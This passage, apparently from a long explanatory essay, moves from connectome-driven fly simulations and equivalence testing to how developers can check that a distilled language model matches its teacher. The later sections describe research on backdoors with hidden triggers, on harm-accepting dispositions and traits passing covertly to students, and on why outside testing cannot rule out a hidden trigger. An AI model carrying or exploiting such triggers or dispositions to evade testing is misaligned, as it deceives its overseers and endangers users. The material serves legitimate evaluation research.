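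Setting the valence by hand is a rescue experiment. If replacing one missing thing restores a behavior, the lesion probably abolished the behavior by removing that thing. With the valence fixed at 1.44, the flies without a mushroom body again reached every source, and the rewired flies reached 2.55 of 3. Intact flies with the valence fixed at zero did not approach the odor at all. The mushroom body therefore helped the flies find the odor only by making the valence large enough.

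The body could already follow an odor without a connectome. Wang-Chen, Stimpfling and colleagues (2024), in *NeuroMechFly v2, simulating embodied sensorimotor control in adult Drosophila*, guided it to an attractive odor and past two repellent ones by comparing odor intensities on its left and right. They weighted attractive and repellent odors with opposite signs. Minnick and colleagues' rule makes a similar comparison, but the network's valence determines whether the fly turns toward the odor or away from it.

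### What the 95 percent shows

The network could produce a suitable valence while barely distinguishing between inputs. In the intact fly, the mushroom body's output neurons averaged about 154 spikes per 50 milliseconds, and this average varied by less than 1 percent across 180 runs. The smell neurons received the same total stimulation wherever the fly was, so the network received no information about odor strength. In tests outside the body, about two thirds of the odor-memory cells kept firing after the stimulation stopped.

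Even the right balance between approach and avoidance was unnecessary. If all 104 output neurons had fired equally often and produced 154 spikes in total, the valence would have been 1.98 before the cap of 1.5, because three times as many of them drive approach as avoidance. That is higher than the real network's 1.41. The rewired network's output neurons produced only 7.5 spikes, and the same calculation gives 0.10, close to the actual 0.11. The valence therefore mostly reflects how active the mushroom body is. Minnick and colleagues also tried a readout that added up all the output neurons' spikes, with similar results: 29.20 sources for the measured wiring and 3.50 for the rewired network.

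*The cyborg fly* tested the role of the rule directly by rebuilding the whole system from its published description.

| Version | Measured wiring | Rewired | Mushroom body removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minnick and colleagues | 30.25 | 5.80 | 3.45 |
| Rebuilt | 22.8 | 6.2 | 2.7 |
| Rebuilt, valence fixed at 1 | 23.5 | 22.9 | 24.8 |
| Rebuilt, odor rule switched off | 1.9 | Not reported | Not reported |

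With the odor rule switched off, the intact fly did no better than a random walk, though its network still produced the full valence. With the valence fixed, all three networks found about the same number of sources. The rebuilt version found 71 percent of the sources instead of 95, so it missed the accuracy target its author had set in advance. But the original team's rescue experiment points to the same conclusion.

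The 95 percent figure shows that, in the measured wiring, a signal from the smell neurons can pass through several layers of cells and strongly activate the mushroom body's output neurons, but not that the connectome locates an odor or plans a route to it. The fly also relied on a hand-written rule to avoid the walls, although the steering neuron DNa02 could influence which way it turned. Minnick and colleagues acknowledge in their discussion that the experiments test only the valence the connectome supplies to the odor rule.

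### What the rewiring changed

Park's foraging experiments showed that scrambling can create a shortcut from smell to movement, which helped the scrambled networks. Minnick and colleagues' scramble also leaves the ends of the network unprotected, so it could create similar shortcuts. Such shortcuts would help little here, because the rule itself compares the smells and does most of the steering.

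The opposite problem is more serious. In the measured wiring, the smell neurons send many of their synapses to a small region that passes the signal to the mushroom body. The scramble spreads those synapses across the whole nervous system. In the one rewired run where the team recorded every neuron, only 2 percent of the mushroom body's neurons were active, compared with 77 percent in the intact fly. The score of 18 percent therefore shows that breaking the route to the mushroom body lowers the valence, but it is little evidence of whether the precise connections along that route matter.

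Scrambling also changed the route to the legs, and the rewired flies' leg motor neurons were only 64 percent as active as normal. The lower activity can't explain most of their failure, since they reached 2.55 of 3 sources once the team fixed the valence, though leg activity stayed low. Class-preserving rewiring would be a better test of the precise wiring.

The team chose the divisor of 37.35 by measuring the intact network's output, then used the same value for the rewired network, which also weakens the comparison however the wiring is scrambled. Liu criticized this kind of reused tuning. When *The cyborg fly* ran a male fly's connectome and set the divisor separately for each network, the rewired network had a valence of 1.27 and found 23.6 sources, more than the 19.7 found with the real wiring.

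Minnick and colleagues avoided these problems in some of their experiments in the body by switching off every turning rule. Stimulating DNa01 on the left turned the fly 116 degrees left, and stimulating it on the right turned the fly 150 degrees right. In the rewired networks, stimulating either side turned the fly left. Turning toward the stimulated side matches the effect of DNa01 in living flies and depends on the wiring, so it is better evidence for the connectome than the navigation score. But the match did not extend to every neuron they tested. DNa02 had little effect from either side, and DNp09 slowed the fly instead of making it walk forward.

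### Learning to avoid an odor

Minnick and colleagues also tested whether the fly could learn. When a living fly is punished while smelling an odor, dopamine weakens the synapses between the active odor-memory cells and some of the mushroom body's output neurons. The team imposed a similar rule on 8,377 connections in the model, mostly affecting output neurons that drive approach. They gave each fly six training episodes that paired the odor with the punishment signal. The valence fell from 1.41 to −0.33. All 20 flies reached the odor before training, and none did afterward.

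This was not learning in the usual sense, because the model had not associated the odor with punishment. Control flies that received the punishment signal without the odor later avoided the odor as strongly as flies that had received both. The model's odor-memory cells were active whether or not there was an odor, so the punishment weakened their synapses either way.

The cause was probably a group of excitatory neurons in the fly's smell center. In living flies they act largely through electrical synapses, but the model treats all their chemical synapses as strongly excitatory, which creates a self-sustaining loop of activity. The team repeated the training with the adjusted network described earlier, in which these neurons have 15% of their original output. Punishment together with the odor lowered the valence to −0.53, and no fly reached the source. Punishment alone left the valence at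 1.38, and all 20 flies still reached the source.

This is a better result than the navigation score because the difference between the two training conditions came from a correction that was not meant to improve learning. The team had chosen the value of 0.15 to get a realistic response to odors.

The trained flies' avoidance, however, depended heavily on the team's choices. Punishment mostly weakened the input to neurons that drive approach, and the hand-written rule turned the resulting negative valence into avoidance. When the team used the output neurons' total activity, which can't be negative, as the valence, at least 19 of 20 trained flies still reached the source. When they kept the original readout but let punishment weaken all the connections from odor-memory cells to output neurons, the valence was near zero, and most flies walked past the source without turning toward or away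 from it.

The flies in the body encountered only one odor, which activated nearly all of their smell neurons, so they may have learned to avoid any smell. In tests without the body, the corrected network distinguished some odors. After training on one odor, the response to a completely different odor fell by only 13 to 28 percent as much as the response to the trained one. When the two odors shared three of their five smell channels, it fell by at least 70 percent as much. Training a fly in the body on one odor and then offering it another would show whether that distinction affects its behavior.

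## How close is close enough, and how much testing that takes

Training prevented all 20 of Minnick and colleagues' simulated flies from reaching an odor, a change in behavior that was clear without statistics. Showing that two systems behave the same is harder. A test can miss a difference because the difference is small or because the sample is too small, and an ordinary significance test doesn't distinguish between these two causes.

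### Why "no significant difference" is not a match

Suppose a company has trained a small language model, the student, to imitate a larger one, the teacher. Language models generate text partly at random, so the teacher doesn't always give the same answer twice. A tester runs the teacher twice on each prompt in a sample, and its two answers agree 92 percent of the time. On a second, independent sample, the student's answer agrees with the teacher's 89 percent of the time, 3 points lower.

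A standard significance test gives the probability of seeing a gap at least this large if there were no true difference. With 200 prompts in each sample, that probability is about 31 percent, far above the usual cutoff of 5 percent. The tester could therefore report "no significant difference" and declare a match, even though the same data are compatible with a student that agrees 7 points less often. With even fewer prompts, a tester could have reached the same conclusion about a much worse student.

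This mistake is common. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, found 108 articles in one psychology journal that used the words "no effect". Almost all of them based the claim only on a nonsignificant result.

### Two one-sided tests

The two one-sided tests procedure puts the burden of proof on the person claiming a match. It comes from drug research, where a company may want to show that a cheaper drug works as well as an existing one. The tester fixes an equivalence margin, here 5 points. One test's null hypothesis is that the student's agreement is at least 5 points lower than the teacher's, and the other's is that it is at least 5 points higher. The tester declares a match only after rejecting both.

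If each test uses a 5 percent cutoff, this is the same as requiring the whole 90 percent confidence interval of the difference to lie inside the margin. (The interval is 90 percent rather than 95 because it leaves out 5 percent on each side.) For two agreement rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, each measured on $n$ prompts, the interval is approximately

$$(p_2-p_1) \pm 1.645\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

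The table shows the result for rates of 92 and 89 percent.

| Prompts per sample | 90% interval, in points | Significantly different? | Match within 5 points? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | −7.8 to 1.8 | No | Not shown |
| 1,000 | −5.2 to −0.8 | Yes | Not shown |
| 4,000 | −4.1 to −1.9 | Yes | Shown |

With 1,000 prompts, the interval extends just past −5, so the tester can't rule out a difference larger than the margin. With 4,000, the student is within the margin and also measurably different from the teacher. Both can be true because a large sample can detect a difference too small to matter, as Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026) point out in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*.

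The number of prompts needed depends on how close the true difference is to the margin. To have an 80 percent chance of showing the match, the tester needs about 500 prompts per sample if the student truly agrees with the teacher as often as the teacher agrees with itself. That rises to about 2,700 if the student's true rate is 3 points lower and 11,000 if it is 4 points lower. A tighter margin also requires more data. According to Lakens, comparing two group averages with the same 80 percent chance takes 70 observations per group for a margin of half a standard deviation and 1,713 for a margin of a tenth.

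Using the same prompts for both comparisons can save a lot of work, because a prompt with one obvious answer tends to produce agreement in both. If the two outcomes had a correlation of 0.5, for example, 1,000 prompts would give an interval of about −4.5 to −1.5 and show the match. (Researchers have also built specialized tests for language-model services, which the next section covers.)

### Choosing the margin

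Tomek and colleagues recommend setting the margin at the smallest difference that would matter. Their example is a drug that halves the force of a muscle, perhaps by making it more acidic. Earlier work suggests that acidity alone would have to change by about 0.3 pH units to halve the force, so they set a cautious margin of ±0.1. If the measured change falls within that margin, acidity alone is unlikely to explain the weakness. Other margins are set by convention. For two versions of a drug to count as equivalent, the 90 percent interval for the ratio of their average levels in the body must lie between 0.80 and 1.25. Because 1.25 is 1 divided by 0.80, the result doesn't depend on which version is the reference.

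When researchers have no other basis for choosing a margin, Lakens proposes using the smallest difference they have the resources to test reliably. With 100 people per group, that is about 0.41 standard deviations. This approach is useful for planning a study but defines a match poorly, because a smaller budget would produce a wider margin. When the choice of margin is debatable, testers can report how the result depends on it, as Park did for a comparison that passed at ±0.10 but not at ±0.075.

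### The best score a model could get

The teacher in the example agrees with itself only 92 percent of the time, so it would be unreasonable to expect 100 percent from the student. Neuroscientists have the same problem when they score a model by the correlation between its predictions and brain recordings. A brain's recorded response to the same picture varies randomly from one viewing to the next, and a model can't predict that variation. The noise ceiling is the best score a model can be expected to reach despite it.

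Maier, Gruaz and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores*, analyze how researchers estimate this ceiling. In the simplest case, each recording is the sum of a response that repeats exactly, with variance $\sigma_s^2$, and independent noise, with variance $\sigma_\eta^2$. If researchers average $n$ recordings, the ceiling is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_s^2+\sigma_\eta^2/n}}$$

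Suppose the noise has three times the variance of the repeatable response. The ceiling is then 0.5 for a single recording and 0.89 for an average of 12. A model that scores 0.45 is therefore close to the ceiling in the first case and about halfway to it in the second.

Two single recordings would have a correlation of 0.25 because both contain noise. A perfect model has no noise, so it can predict a recording better than another recording does. Similarly, if eight in ten flies extend the proboscis in response to sugar, two randomly chosen flies do the same thing 68 percent of the time, but a model that always predicts extension agrees with a random fly 80 percent of the time.

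A student could likewise agree with its teacher more than 92 percent of the time by always giving the teacher's most common answer to each prompt. If the goal is to match the teacher's whole range of answers, a score above the teacher's agreement with itself is also a sign of a difference. The tester should also run the student twice on each prompt to see whether its answers vary as much as the teacher's.

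Researchers can't observe the repeatable response directly, so they estimate the ceiling. A common method splits the recordings into two halves, averages each half and calculates the correlation $r$ between the averages. The estimated ceiling is $\sqrt{2r/(1+r)}$. In the example with 12 recordings, $r$ is 0.67 and the formula gives 0.89, the correct value. Leaving out the square root, a common error according to Maier and colleagues, would give 0.80, and a model with that score would wrongly look perfect.

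The estimates are also too low when the repeated recordings come from different people. Researchers usually fit a model to each person separately, so it can capture features of that person's response that don't appear in anyone else's recordings. If half the variance of each person's repeatable response is common to everyone and half is unique, comparing one person with the average of a very large group would give only 71 percent of the true ceiling. A perfect model would then appear to score 141 percent of what is possible.

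One popular method predicts a person's recording from everyone else's and extrapolates to an infinitely large group. Maier and colleagues found that this method also tends to underestimate the ceiling, which may explain why models often score above it. They recommend reporting a range when only a lower limit for the ceiling is known. For example, a raw score of 0.4 with an estimated ceiling of at least 0.5 would mean that the model has reached between 40 and 80 percent of the best possible score.

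### Using other animals as the standard

A noise ceiling shows how well a perfect model could do, but not how good a model has to be. In *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*, Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025) propose that a model should differ from a brain no more than brains differ from each other, in both behavior and neural activity. This standard is attractive because the modeler doesn't choose the margin, and because it can show when a dataset has become too easy. On a classic set of recordings from monkey visual cortex, models already predict neurons about 90 percent as well as other monkeys' neurons do, but in part of the frontal cortex they are still far behind.

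Under the formal rule, researchers measure the distances between every pair of animals and from the model to each animal. The model passes if a statistical test finds no significant difference between the two sets and a summary, such as the median, doesn't show the model to be systematically further away. The first condition repeats the mistake of treating a nonsignificant result as a match. With three animals and a symmetric distance, each set contains three numbers. Even if all the model's distances were larger than all the animals', a standard rank test would give a p-value of 0.10, so no model could fail this condition at the 0.05 level. The second condition could still reject a poor model, but it doesn't specify how much larger the model's distances may be. A better rule would set a margin for the difference in average distance and require the confidence interval for that difference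 to lie within the margin.

Feather and colleagues acknowledge that limited data can make their test too lenient. They suggest measuring how the similarity between animals changes as researchers record more neurons, show more stimuli and repeat each stimulus more often. These measurements would help researchers decide what data to collect, but they don't fix the decision rule.

Comparing neural activity also requires mapping one brain's neurons onto another's, since the neurons in most brains don't correspond one to one. A flexible mapping can make a poor model look good, as the digital sphinx's trained decoder did. *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (2025) proposes using the strictest kind of mapping that still works between animals, and applying it in both directions between model and brain, to test whether the model can "masquerade as a typical animal subject".

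### When the differences come from the measurement

Using animals as the standard assumes that researchers know how much animals differ. For connectomes, part of the apparent difference between animals comes from how people made the maps. *Reconstruction Differences Rival Individual Differences in the Fly Compass Connectome* (Yad and Nabila, 2026) compares the compass circuit in four flies and in five alternative reconstructions of the same flies. Its main measure is based on how connections are distributed around the compass. A distance of 0.10 means that about a tenth of the connection strength would have to move to a different relative position for the two circuits to match.

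| What changed | Distance |
|---|---|
| Rules for filtering out connections, same fly | 0.022 to 0.038 |
| Software for detecting synapses, same fly | 0.084 and 0.090 |
| Proofreading release, same fly | 0.000 in one fly, 0.104 in another |
| The fly | 0.108 to 0.212 |

Changing the synapse-detection software therefore changed the circuit about 80 percent as much as switching between the two most similar flies. On other measures, the figure ranged from 56 to 115 percent. The result for proofreading depends more on the measure. The proofreading distance of 0.104 is almost as large as the smallest distance between flies, but on a neuron-by-neuron comparison of connection strengths, proofreading made only 15 percent as much difference as switching between the two most similar flies.

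The distances between flies reflect differences in reconstruction methods as well as biology, because only one pair of flies came from similar methods. An equivalence margin based on these distances would include measurement error and would probably be too wide. More reconstructions of the same fly would show how much to subtract.

A small difference in wiring can also cause a large difference in behavior. Yad and Nabila trained 40 networks to remember a heading, using the main reconstruction of each of the four flies. The 36 that learned the task had errors of 0.3 to 1.6 degrees (guessing gives 90). Making every connection 1 percent stronger or weaker raised the error to between 10 and 28 degrees. Switching networks trained on a male fly's wiring to a version of the same wiring that kept more of the weak connections raised their error to between 13 and 74 degrees, though the distance between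 the two versions was only 0.022.

This fragility probably comes from the training rather than the fly. Training with random disturbances made the networks more robust, but it also increased their errors on their own wiring. In living flies, the compass drifts gradually in the dark. Still, the fragility means a modeler can't assume that keeping the wiring within a set margin will keep the behavior within one too.

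### Failures too rare to appear in the test

An agreement rate counts every disagreement equally. A student that is 3 points below its teacher might differ only on harmless details, or it might sometimes recommend a fatal dose of a drug. The tester needs to separately count failures that should almost never happen and work out how many the test could have missed.

If failures occur at a rate $p$, the probability of seeing none in $n$ independent tests is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate that is still compatible with a clean result, at 95 percent confidence, is the one for which this probability is 5 percent:

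$$(1-p)^n=0.05, \qquad p\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

After 1,000 tests without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 0.3 percent. At that rate, a service that answers a million prompts a day would produce 3,000 failures daily. Lowering that upper limit to 1 in 100,000 takes 300,000 tests without a failure, and a single failure among them would raise the limit to about 1 in 63,000.

The approximation is slightly too high for small samples, but the exact limit is still large. If none of the ten flies in one of Shiu and colleagues' tests extended the rostrum, up to 26 percent of such flies might still extend it.

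The limit applies only if the tests are independent and their inputs come from the same distribution as the inputs in actual use. A thousand rewordings of 50 questions provide much less evidence than a thousand separate questions. Random tests can also miss failures on rare topics. Suppose a student always fails on questions about one uncommon disease, and these make up 1 in 10,000 prompts. A test of 1,000 random prompts has only about a 10 percent chance of including one. The overall failure rate would indeed be low, but a doctor who treats that disease would see the student fail on every question about it.

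Testers can often find such failures faster by writing difficult prompts. But if they find none, the 3/n rule doesn't apply, because the prompts are not a random sample of those the student will receive.

### Why finite testing can't identify an unknown machine

A set of tests that guarantees a match on every possible input would be better. Computer scientists have used finite-state machines, which have a limited number of internal states, to study when this is possible. Each input produces an output and may move the machine to another state. For example, a simple turnstile has two states, locked and unlocked, and two inputs, a coin and a push.

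Edward Moore proved in 1956 that no finite experiment can identify a completely unknown machine of this kind. However many tests someone runs, other machines would have given the same results but would behave differently on some further test. Fields (2012) explains in *Bell's Theorem from Moore's Theorem* that experiments can put a lower bound on the number of states a machine has, but never an upper bound.

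A finite set of tests can't guarantee that two systems match unless the tester assumes something about the possible faults. Suppose the longest test of a turnstile uses 100 inputs. A faulty turnstile could pass every test by counting its inputs, behaving correctly for the first 100 and then letting everyone through for free. *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines* (Vaandrager and Melse, 2024) uses the same reasoning to show why testers need such an assumption.

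One such assumption is a limit on the number of states. Vasilevskii in 1973 and Chow in 1978 independently showed how to build a finite set of tests that catches every fault in a machine within that limit. Their method brings the machine to each state in the specification, tries every sequence of inputs up to a certain length, and then uses further inputs to check which state the machine has reached. If the specification has $s$ states and $q$ possible inputs, and the real machine may have up to $e$ extra states, the number of tests is on the order of

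$$s^2\,q^{\,e+1}$$

according to *Conformance Testing of Mealy Machines Under Input Restrictions* (2022). For the turnstile, this gives about 8 tests with no extra states, 8,000 with ten and 8 million with twenty.

The number of tests quickly becomes impractical for real software. Vaandrager and Melse cite a model of a program that manages internet connections, with 55 states and 13 inputs. The formula gives about 39,000 tests if the program has no more states than the model, and 15 billion if it may have five more. One more yes-or-no variable could double the number of states to 110, which would require more than $10^{65}$ tests.

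Vaandrager and Melse assume, more realistically, that any extra states lie within a few inputs of states the tester already knows how to reach. They prove that two established methods catch every fault under this assumption. If the extra states of the internet program are at most two inputs away, the guarantee covers versions with up to 9,309 states. But the number of tests still grows exponentially with the number of inputs allowed, and the guarantee doesn't cover a fault that appears only after a long, specific sequence of inputs.

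These methods help little with large neural networks. A network running on a computer has a finite number of states, but the limit is too high to be useful. If each of the 127,400 neurons in the whole-brain fly model could only be on or off, the model could have $2^{127{,}400}$ states, a number with more than 38,000 digits. A language model also has far more possible inputs than a turnstile. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) allows $10^{15}$ sequences of just three tokens, so a tester can't try them all even from one starting point.

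The faults that worry people can also depend on long sequences. Moore described machines that work like combination locks and reveal a different behavior only after the right series of inputs. A student that behaves normally until a prompt contains a particular ten-token phrase would work the same way. With the same vocabulary, ten tokens chosen at random would match that phrase once in $10^{50}$ attempts. Someone who can test such a model only from the outside can estimate how often it fails on inputs drawn from a stated distribution, but can't rule out a hidden trigger.

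## Testing whether a distilled AI model matches its teacher

In distillation, developers train one AI model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. They usually do this to get a smaller model that is cheaper and faster to run. The student can learn from text the teacher wrote or from the probabilities the teacher assigned to each possible next token.

A developer who says that a student matches its teacher could mean any of three things. The first is that the student is as accurate as the teacher. The second is that it gives the same answers, including the same wrong ones, which researchers call fidelity. The third is that it has the same dispositions, and so makes similar choices in situations far from its training data, such as when finishing a task would put someone at risk. A student can match its teacher in one of these ways but not the others, so each claim needs its own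 test.

### Equally accurate models with different answers

Suppose a teacher and a student each get 90 of 100 questions right. The teacher is wrong on questions 1 to 10 and the student is wrong on questions 11 to 20. Their accuracy is identical, but they agree on only 80 questions. Replacing the teacher with the student would change the other 20 answers, 10 of them from right to wrong.

Two models that are each 90 percent accurate must agree on at least 80 percent of questions. If their mistakes were independent, they would both be right on 81 percent of questions on average, so even unrelated models would agree slightly more often than this student and teacher do. A high agreement rate between two accurate models is therefore weak evidence that one has copied the other. The share of the teacher's mistakes that the student repeats is more informative, and in this example it is zero.

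Compressed models show the same problem. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) compared language models with copies that store their weights less precisely. The copies were mostly within 2 percent of the original's accuracy, but up to 13.6 percent of answers flipped from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

Some answers would change even without compression, just as a teacher model doesn't always give the same answers when rerun. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) measures this by rerunning the uncompressed model with its inputs grouped and ordered differently and counting how many answers change.

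### Students that could have matched but didn't

A student can have low fidelity even when it is as large as its teacher. Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) showed this in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* by giving the student the same architecture as its teacher. On handwritten digits, with plenty of extra training images, the student agreed with the teacher on over 99 percent of test images. On photographs of 100 kinds of object, agreement stayed below 80 percent. When the teacher was a group of five networks, the best student reached 86 percent agreement.

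The main obstacle was the training process, which didn't find a matching set of weights from a random start even though one existed. In one experiment, after 300 passes through its training images, the student agreed with its teacher on only 79 percent of them. After 5,000 passes, it agreed on 83 percent. The team then started the student's weights partway between random values and the teacher's final weights. Students that started a quarter of the way or less toward the teacher still failed to match it, while those that started three eighths of the way reached nearly 100 percent agreement.

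Low fidelity can even be useful, because a student must disagree with its teacher to be more accurate. Some of Stanton and colleagues' students were more accurate than their teachers. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) partly revised this picture, finding that agreement with the teacher was associated with most of the benefit of distillation when training data were scarce. Agreement never reached 100 percent, however.

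### Language models that reason differently

Later studies of language models also found that better scores don't guarantee that a student matches its teacher more closely. Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*, distilled models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and tested them on 19 tasks. Average scores rose by up to 10 percent for the smallest students and by about 1.3 percent for the largest. On each of six mathematics tests, students' performance correlated negatively with their agreement with their teachers, and on two of them the correlation was clearly negative.

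Ramesh and colleagues also measured how much the wording of the students' written reasoning overlapped with the teachers', and found that this overlap had almost no relation to the students' scores. A student that used the teacher's logic in different words would have looked unfaithful by this measure, so checking whether the steps are correct is a better test.

*Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026) compared a model distilled to answer medical exam questions with its teacher. The student's accuracy rose from 72.9 to 76.3 percent, but the error rate in its reasoning steps rose from 30.6 to 50.3 percent, compared with 17.3 percent for the teacher. The student had moved closer to the teacher in its answers but further away in its reasoning, which matters if a doctor reads the reasoning to decide whether to trust the answer.

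For agents, which carry out tasks by calling tools, fidelity also covers the steps they take. *Agent trajectories as programs* (2026) compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a student model trained on records of Claude's coding work. The student used all the same kinds of action but shared only about a fifth of the teacher's tool signatures, a measure of how it used its tools. This share was almost the same whether the student succeeded or failed.

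The training method also affects which differences survive. Developers often measure the gap between a teacher's probabilities $P$ and a student's probabilities $Q$ with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_y P(y)\ln\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

Suppose a teacher advises seeing a doctor 80 percent of the time and home treatment 20 percent of the time, and a student always advises seeing a doctor. $D(P\,\|\,Q)$ is infinite because the student never gives an answer that the teacher sometimes gives. The reverse divergence, $D(Q\,\|\,P)$, is only 0.22. In on-policy distillation, the student writes its own responses and the teacher scores them, often using the reverse divergence. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) explains that this aligns the student with the teacher mainly on text the student already tends to write. A tester who also looks only at the student's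 usual responses will not notice that the student never advises home treatment when the teacher sometimes does.

### Equal skill, opposite dispositions

*Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) found that models distilled from a reasoning teacher changed in ways that a test of reasoning would not reveal. On ordinary prompts, they gave stereotyped responses 10.5 percent of the time, compared with 4.9 percent for standard instruction-trained models. They also protected privacy better. In one test, they leaked private information in 50 percent of responses, compared with 97 percent for the standard models. Because these comparisons are with standard models, they don't show whether the distilled models behave like their teachers.

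In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) tested whether the teacher's own dispositions pass to the student. They trained two copies of one model in opposite directions, using 22 short scenarios. One copy became more willing to accept harm to people to complete a task, and the other became less willing. The copies still scored about equally on a broad knowledge test, at 74.0 and 74.5 percent.

Both copies then answered the same science and reasoning questions, and Tang and Yen kept only the correct answers, which contained no harmful requests or refusals. They used these answers to train smaller students built on different base models from the teachers'. The table shows the results for two of the students.

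| Student | Teacher | Accuracy on new questions | Scenarios in which it avoided harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Harm-avoiding | 56% | 59% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Harm-accepting | 58% | 31% |
| Granite-4.1-8B | Harm-avoiding | 64% | 52% |
| Granite-4.1-8B | Harm-accepting | 64% | 28% |

A developer could not have told which teacher a student had from its accuracy, or from two standard tests of whether models refuse harmful requests, which showed no consistent difference. A developer who checked only these measures could have approved both students.

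The effect was weaker with a second pair of teachers built from a Mistral model, and Granite students of one teacher in that pair barely differed from Granite students of the other. But with the original teachers, the effect persisted even when another model rewrote all the answers before training.

Part of the influence came from about 2 percent of the tokens in each response, those where the teacher had written its first choice and the opposite teacher would have chosen differently. When Tang and Yen left these tokens out of training, the gap in harm avoidance fell from 23 to 10 percentage points for Granite and from 28 to 20 for Qwen. Leaving out the same number of random tokens did not reduce the average gap. Two models can therefore choose nearly the same words throughout a test and still pass on very different dispositions.

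### Traits hidden in lists of numbers

In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported a more surprising kind of transfer, which they called subliminal learning. For example, they instructed a teacher to love owls and then asked it to continue lists of numbers. They discarded every response that contained anything but numbers and trained a student on the rest. The student never saw the instruction, but it often named the owl as its favorite animal.

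Their explanation is easiest to see in a very simple model whose output for an input $x$ is $w\cdot x$, where $w$ is its list of weights. Suppose the teacher has the student's starting weights plus a small change $d$ that makes it favor owls. On any input, the teacher's output differs from the student's by $d\cdot x$, and one training step of size $\eta$ changes the student's weights by $\eta(d\cdot x)\,x$. The part of that change in the direction of $d$ is proportional to

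$$\eta\,(d\cdot x)^2$$

which can't be negative. Whatever the input is about, imitating the teacher on it never moves the student's weights away from the teacher's, and usually moves them closer. In a real network, this argument depends on the two models starting with the same weights, because otherwise the same weight may do different jobs in each.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested how much the shared start matters. They trained thousands of students on number lists and compared them with control students whose teachers had no favorite animal. The table counts the runs in which the student was more likely to name the animal than any control was. The last column shows the typical increase in those runs only, so it overstates the average effect across all runs.

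| Relation between teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median increase in those runs, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, data in the same order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different model families (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

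Transfer between unrelated models happens more often than expected by chance, but it is usually weak. This weakness seems to conflict with Stanton and colleagues' finding that giving a student its teacher's *initial* weights made no difference to agreement (77 percent either way). The results probably differ because their teacher had trained from scratch and ended far from its initial weights, whereas a teacher in subliminal learning is usually the student's own base model with an added instruction or a little extra training.

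Reading the training data may not reveal the trait. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's lists with random numbers that appeared as often as in the originals, which removed any pattern in their order. In Pythia models, 40 to 92 percent of the transfer remained, compared with only 5 to 36 percent in OLMo models.

Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that it depended on LoRA, a method that trains small add-on matrices called adapters. The effect was strongest with medium-sized adapters and disappeared when they trained all the model's weights. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, repeated the comparison but tuned the learning rate separately for each adapter size, and the smallest adapters then transferred the trait most strongly. With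 about 26,000 number lists from a teacher that favored cats, a student with the smallest adapter named the cat 87 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent for a fully trained student. Full training needed far more data, but Tang and colleagues achieved transfer with it in a small model. The effect therefore isn't limited to LoRA, and testing one training setup doesn't establish that another is safe.

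Distillation does not pass every behavior to the student. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) gave teachers a backdoor, a hidden trigger that made them refuse requests almost every time. Students trained on the teachers' sampled outputs inherited little of this behavior, while students trained on the teachers' probabilities could inherit much more. A student may therefore lack a rare behavior that its teacher has, or keep one that its developers hoped distillation would remove.

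A test set limited to the intended skill would miss most of these results. In subliminal learning, that skill is continuing lists of numbers, and testing it would never show that the student now favors owls. Asking about the trait directly can also fail to reveal it. Feng and colleagues found that many students answered "Qwen" when asked for their favorite animal in one word, but still mentioned the teacher's animal when asked for a short story. Tests therefore also need everyday requests unrelated to the skill or the suspected trait.

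### Checking which model a service runs

Many developers reach their teacher model through an online service and see only the text it returns. The provider might compress the model to save money, or send some requests to a cheaper one. A tester who doesn't notice the change could compare the student with the wrong teacher.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, detect such changes by comparing responses from the service with responses from a trusted copy. Their statistic, the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), asks whether responses from the same source resemble each other more than responses from different sources do:

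$$\text{MMD}=E[k(y,y')]+E[k(z,z')]-2E[k(y,z)]$$

Here $y$ and $y'$ are two responses from the trusted copy to the same prompt, and $z$ and $z'$ are two from the service. The function $k$ counts the positions at which two responses have the same token or character. If the trusted copy answers "yes" 90 percent of the time and "no" otherwise, two of its one-word answers match 82 percent of the time. If the service answers "yes" half the time and "no" otherwise, its answers match each other 50 percent of the time and match the trusted copy's answers 50 percent of the time. The MMD is $0.82+0.50-1.00=0.32$. The tester then checks how often a value this large would arise if both sets of responses came from the trusted copy.

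With 25 prompts and ten responses to each, the test had a median power (the chance of detecting a real change) of 77.4 percent against compressed models and models that put hidden watermarks in their text. It detected nearly every swap of one model for another, but had only about 75 percent power for some pairs within the Llama family. It was much less able to detect a mild loss of numerical precision. When Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial services running Llama models in 2024, 11 differed from the versions that Meta had released. The test can't show that the other 20 matched, because it sets no equivalence margin.

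The statistic also can't detect differences in how words are combined, because it compares one position at a time. Suppose one model answers "yes, safe" half the time and "no, unsafe" the other half, while another answers "yes, unsafe" and "no, safe" equally often. The models never give the same answer, but each word is equally common at its position in both, so the MMD is zero.

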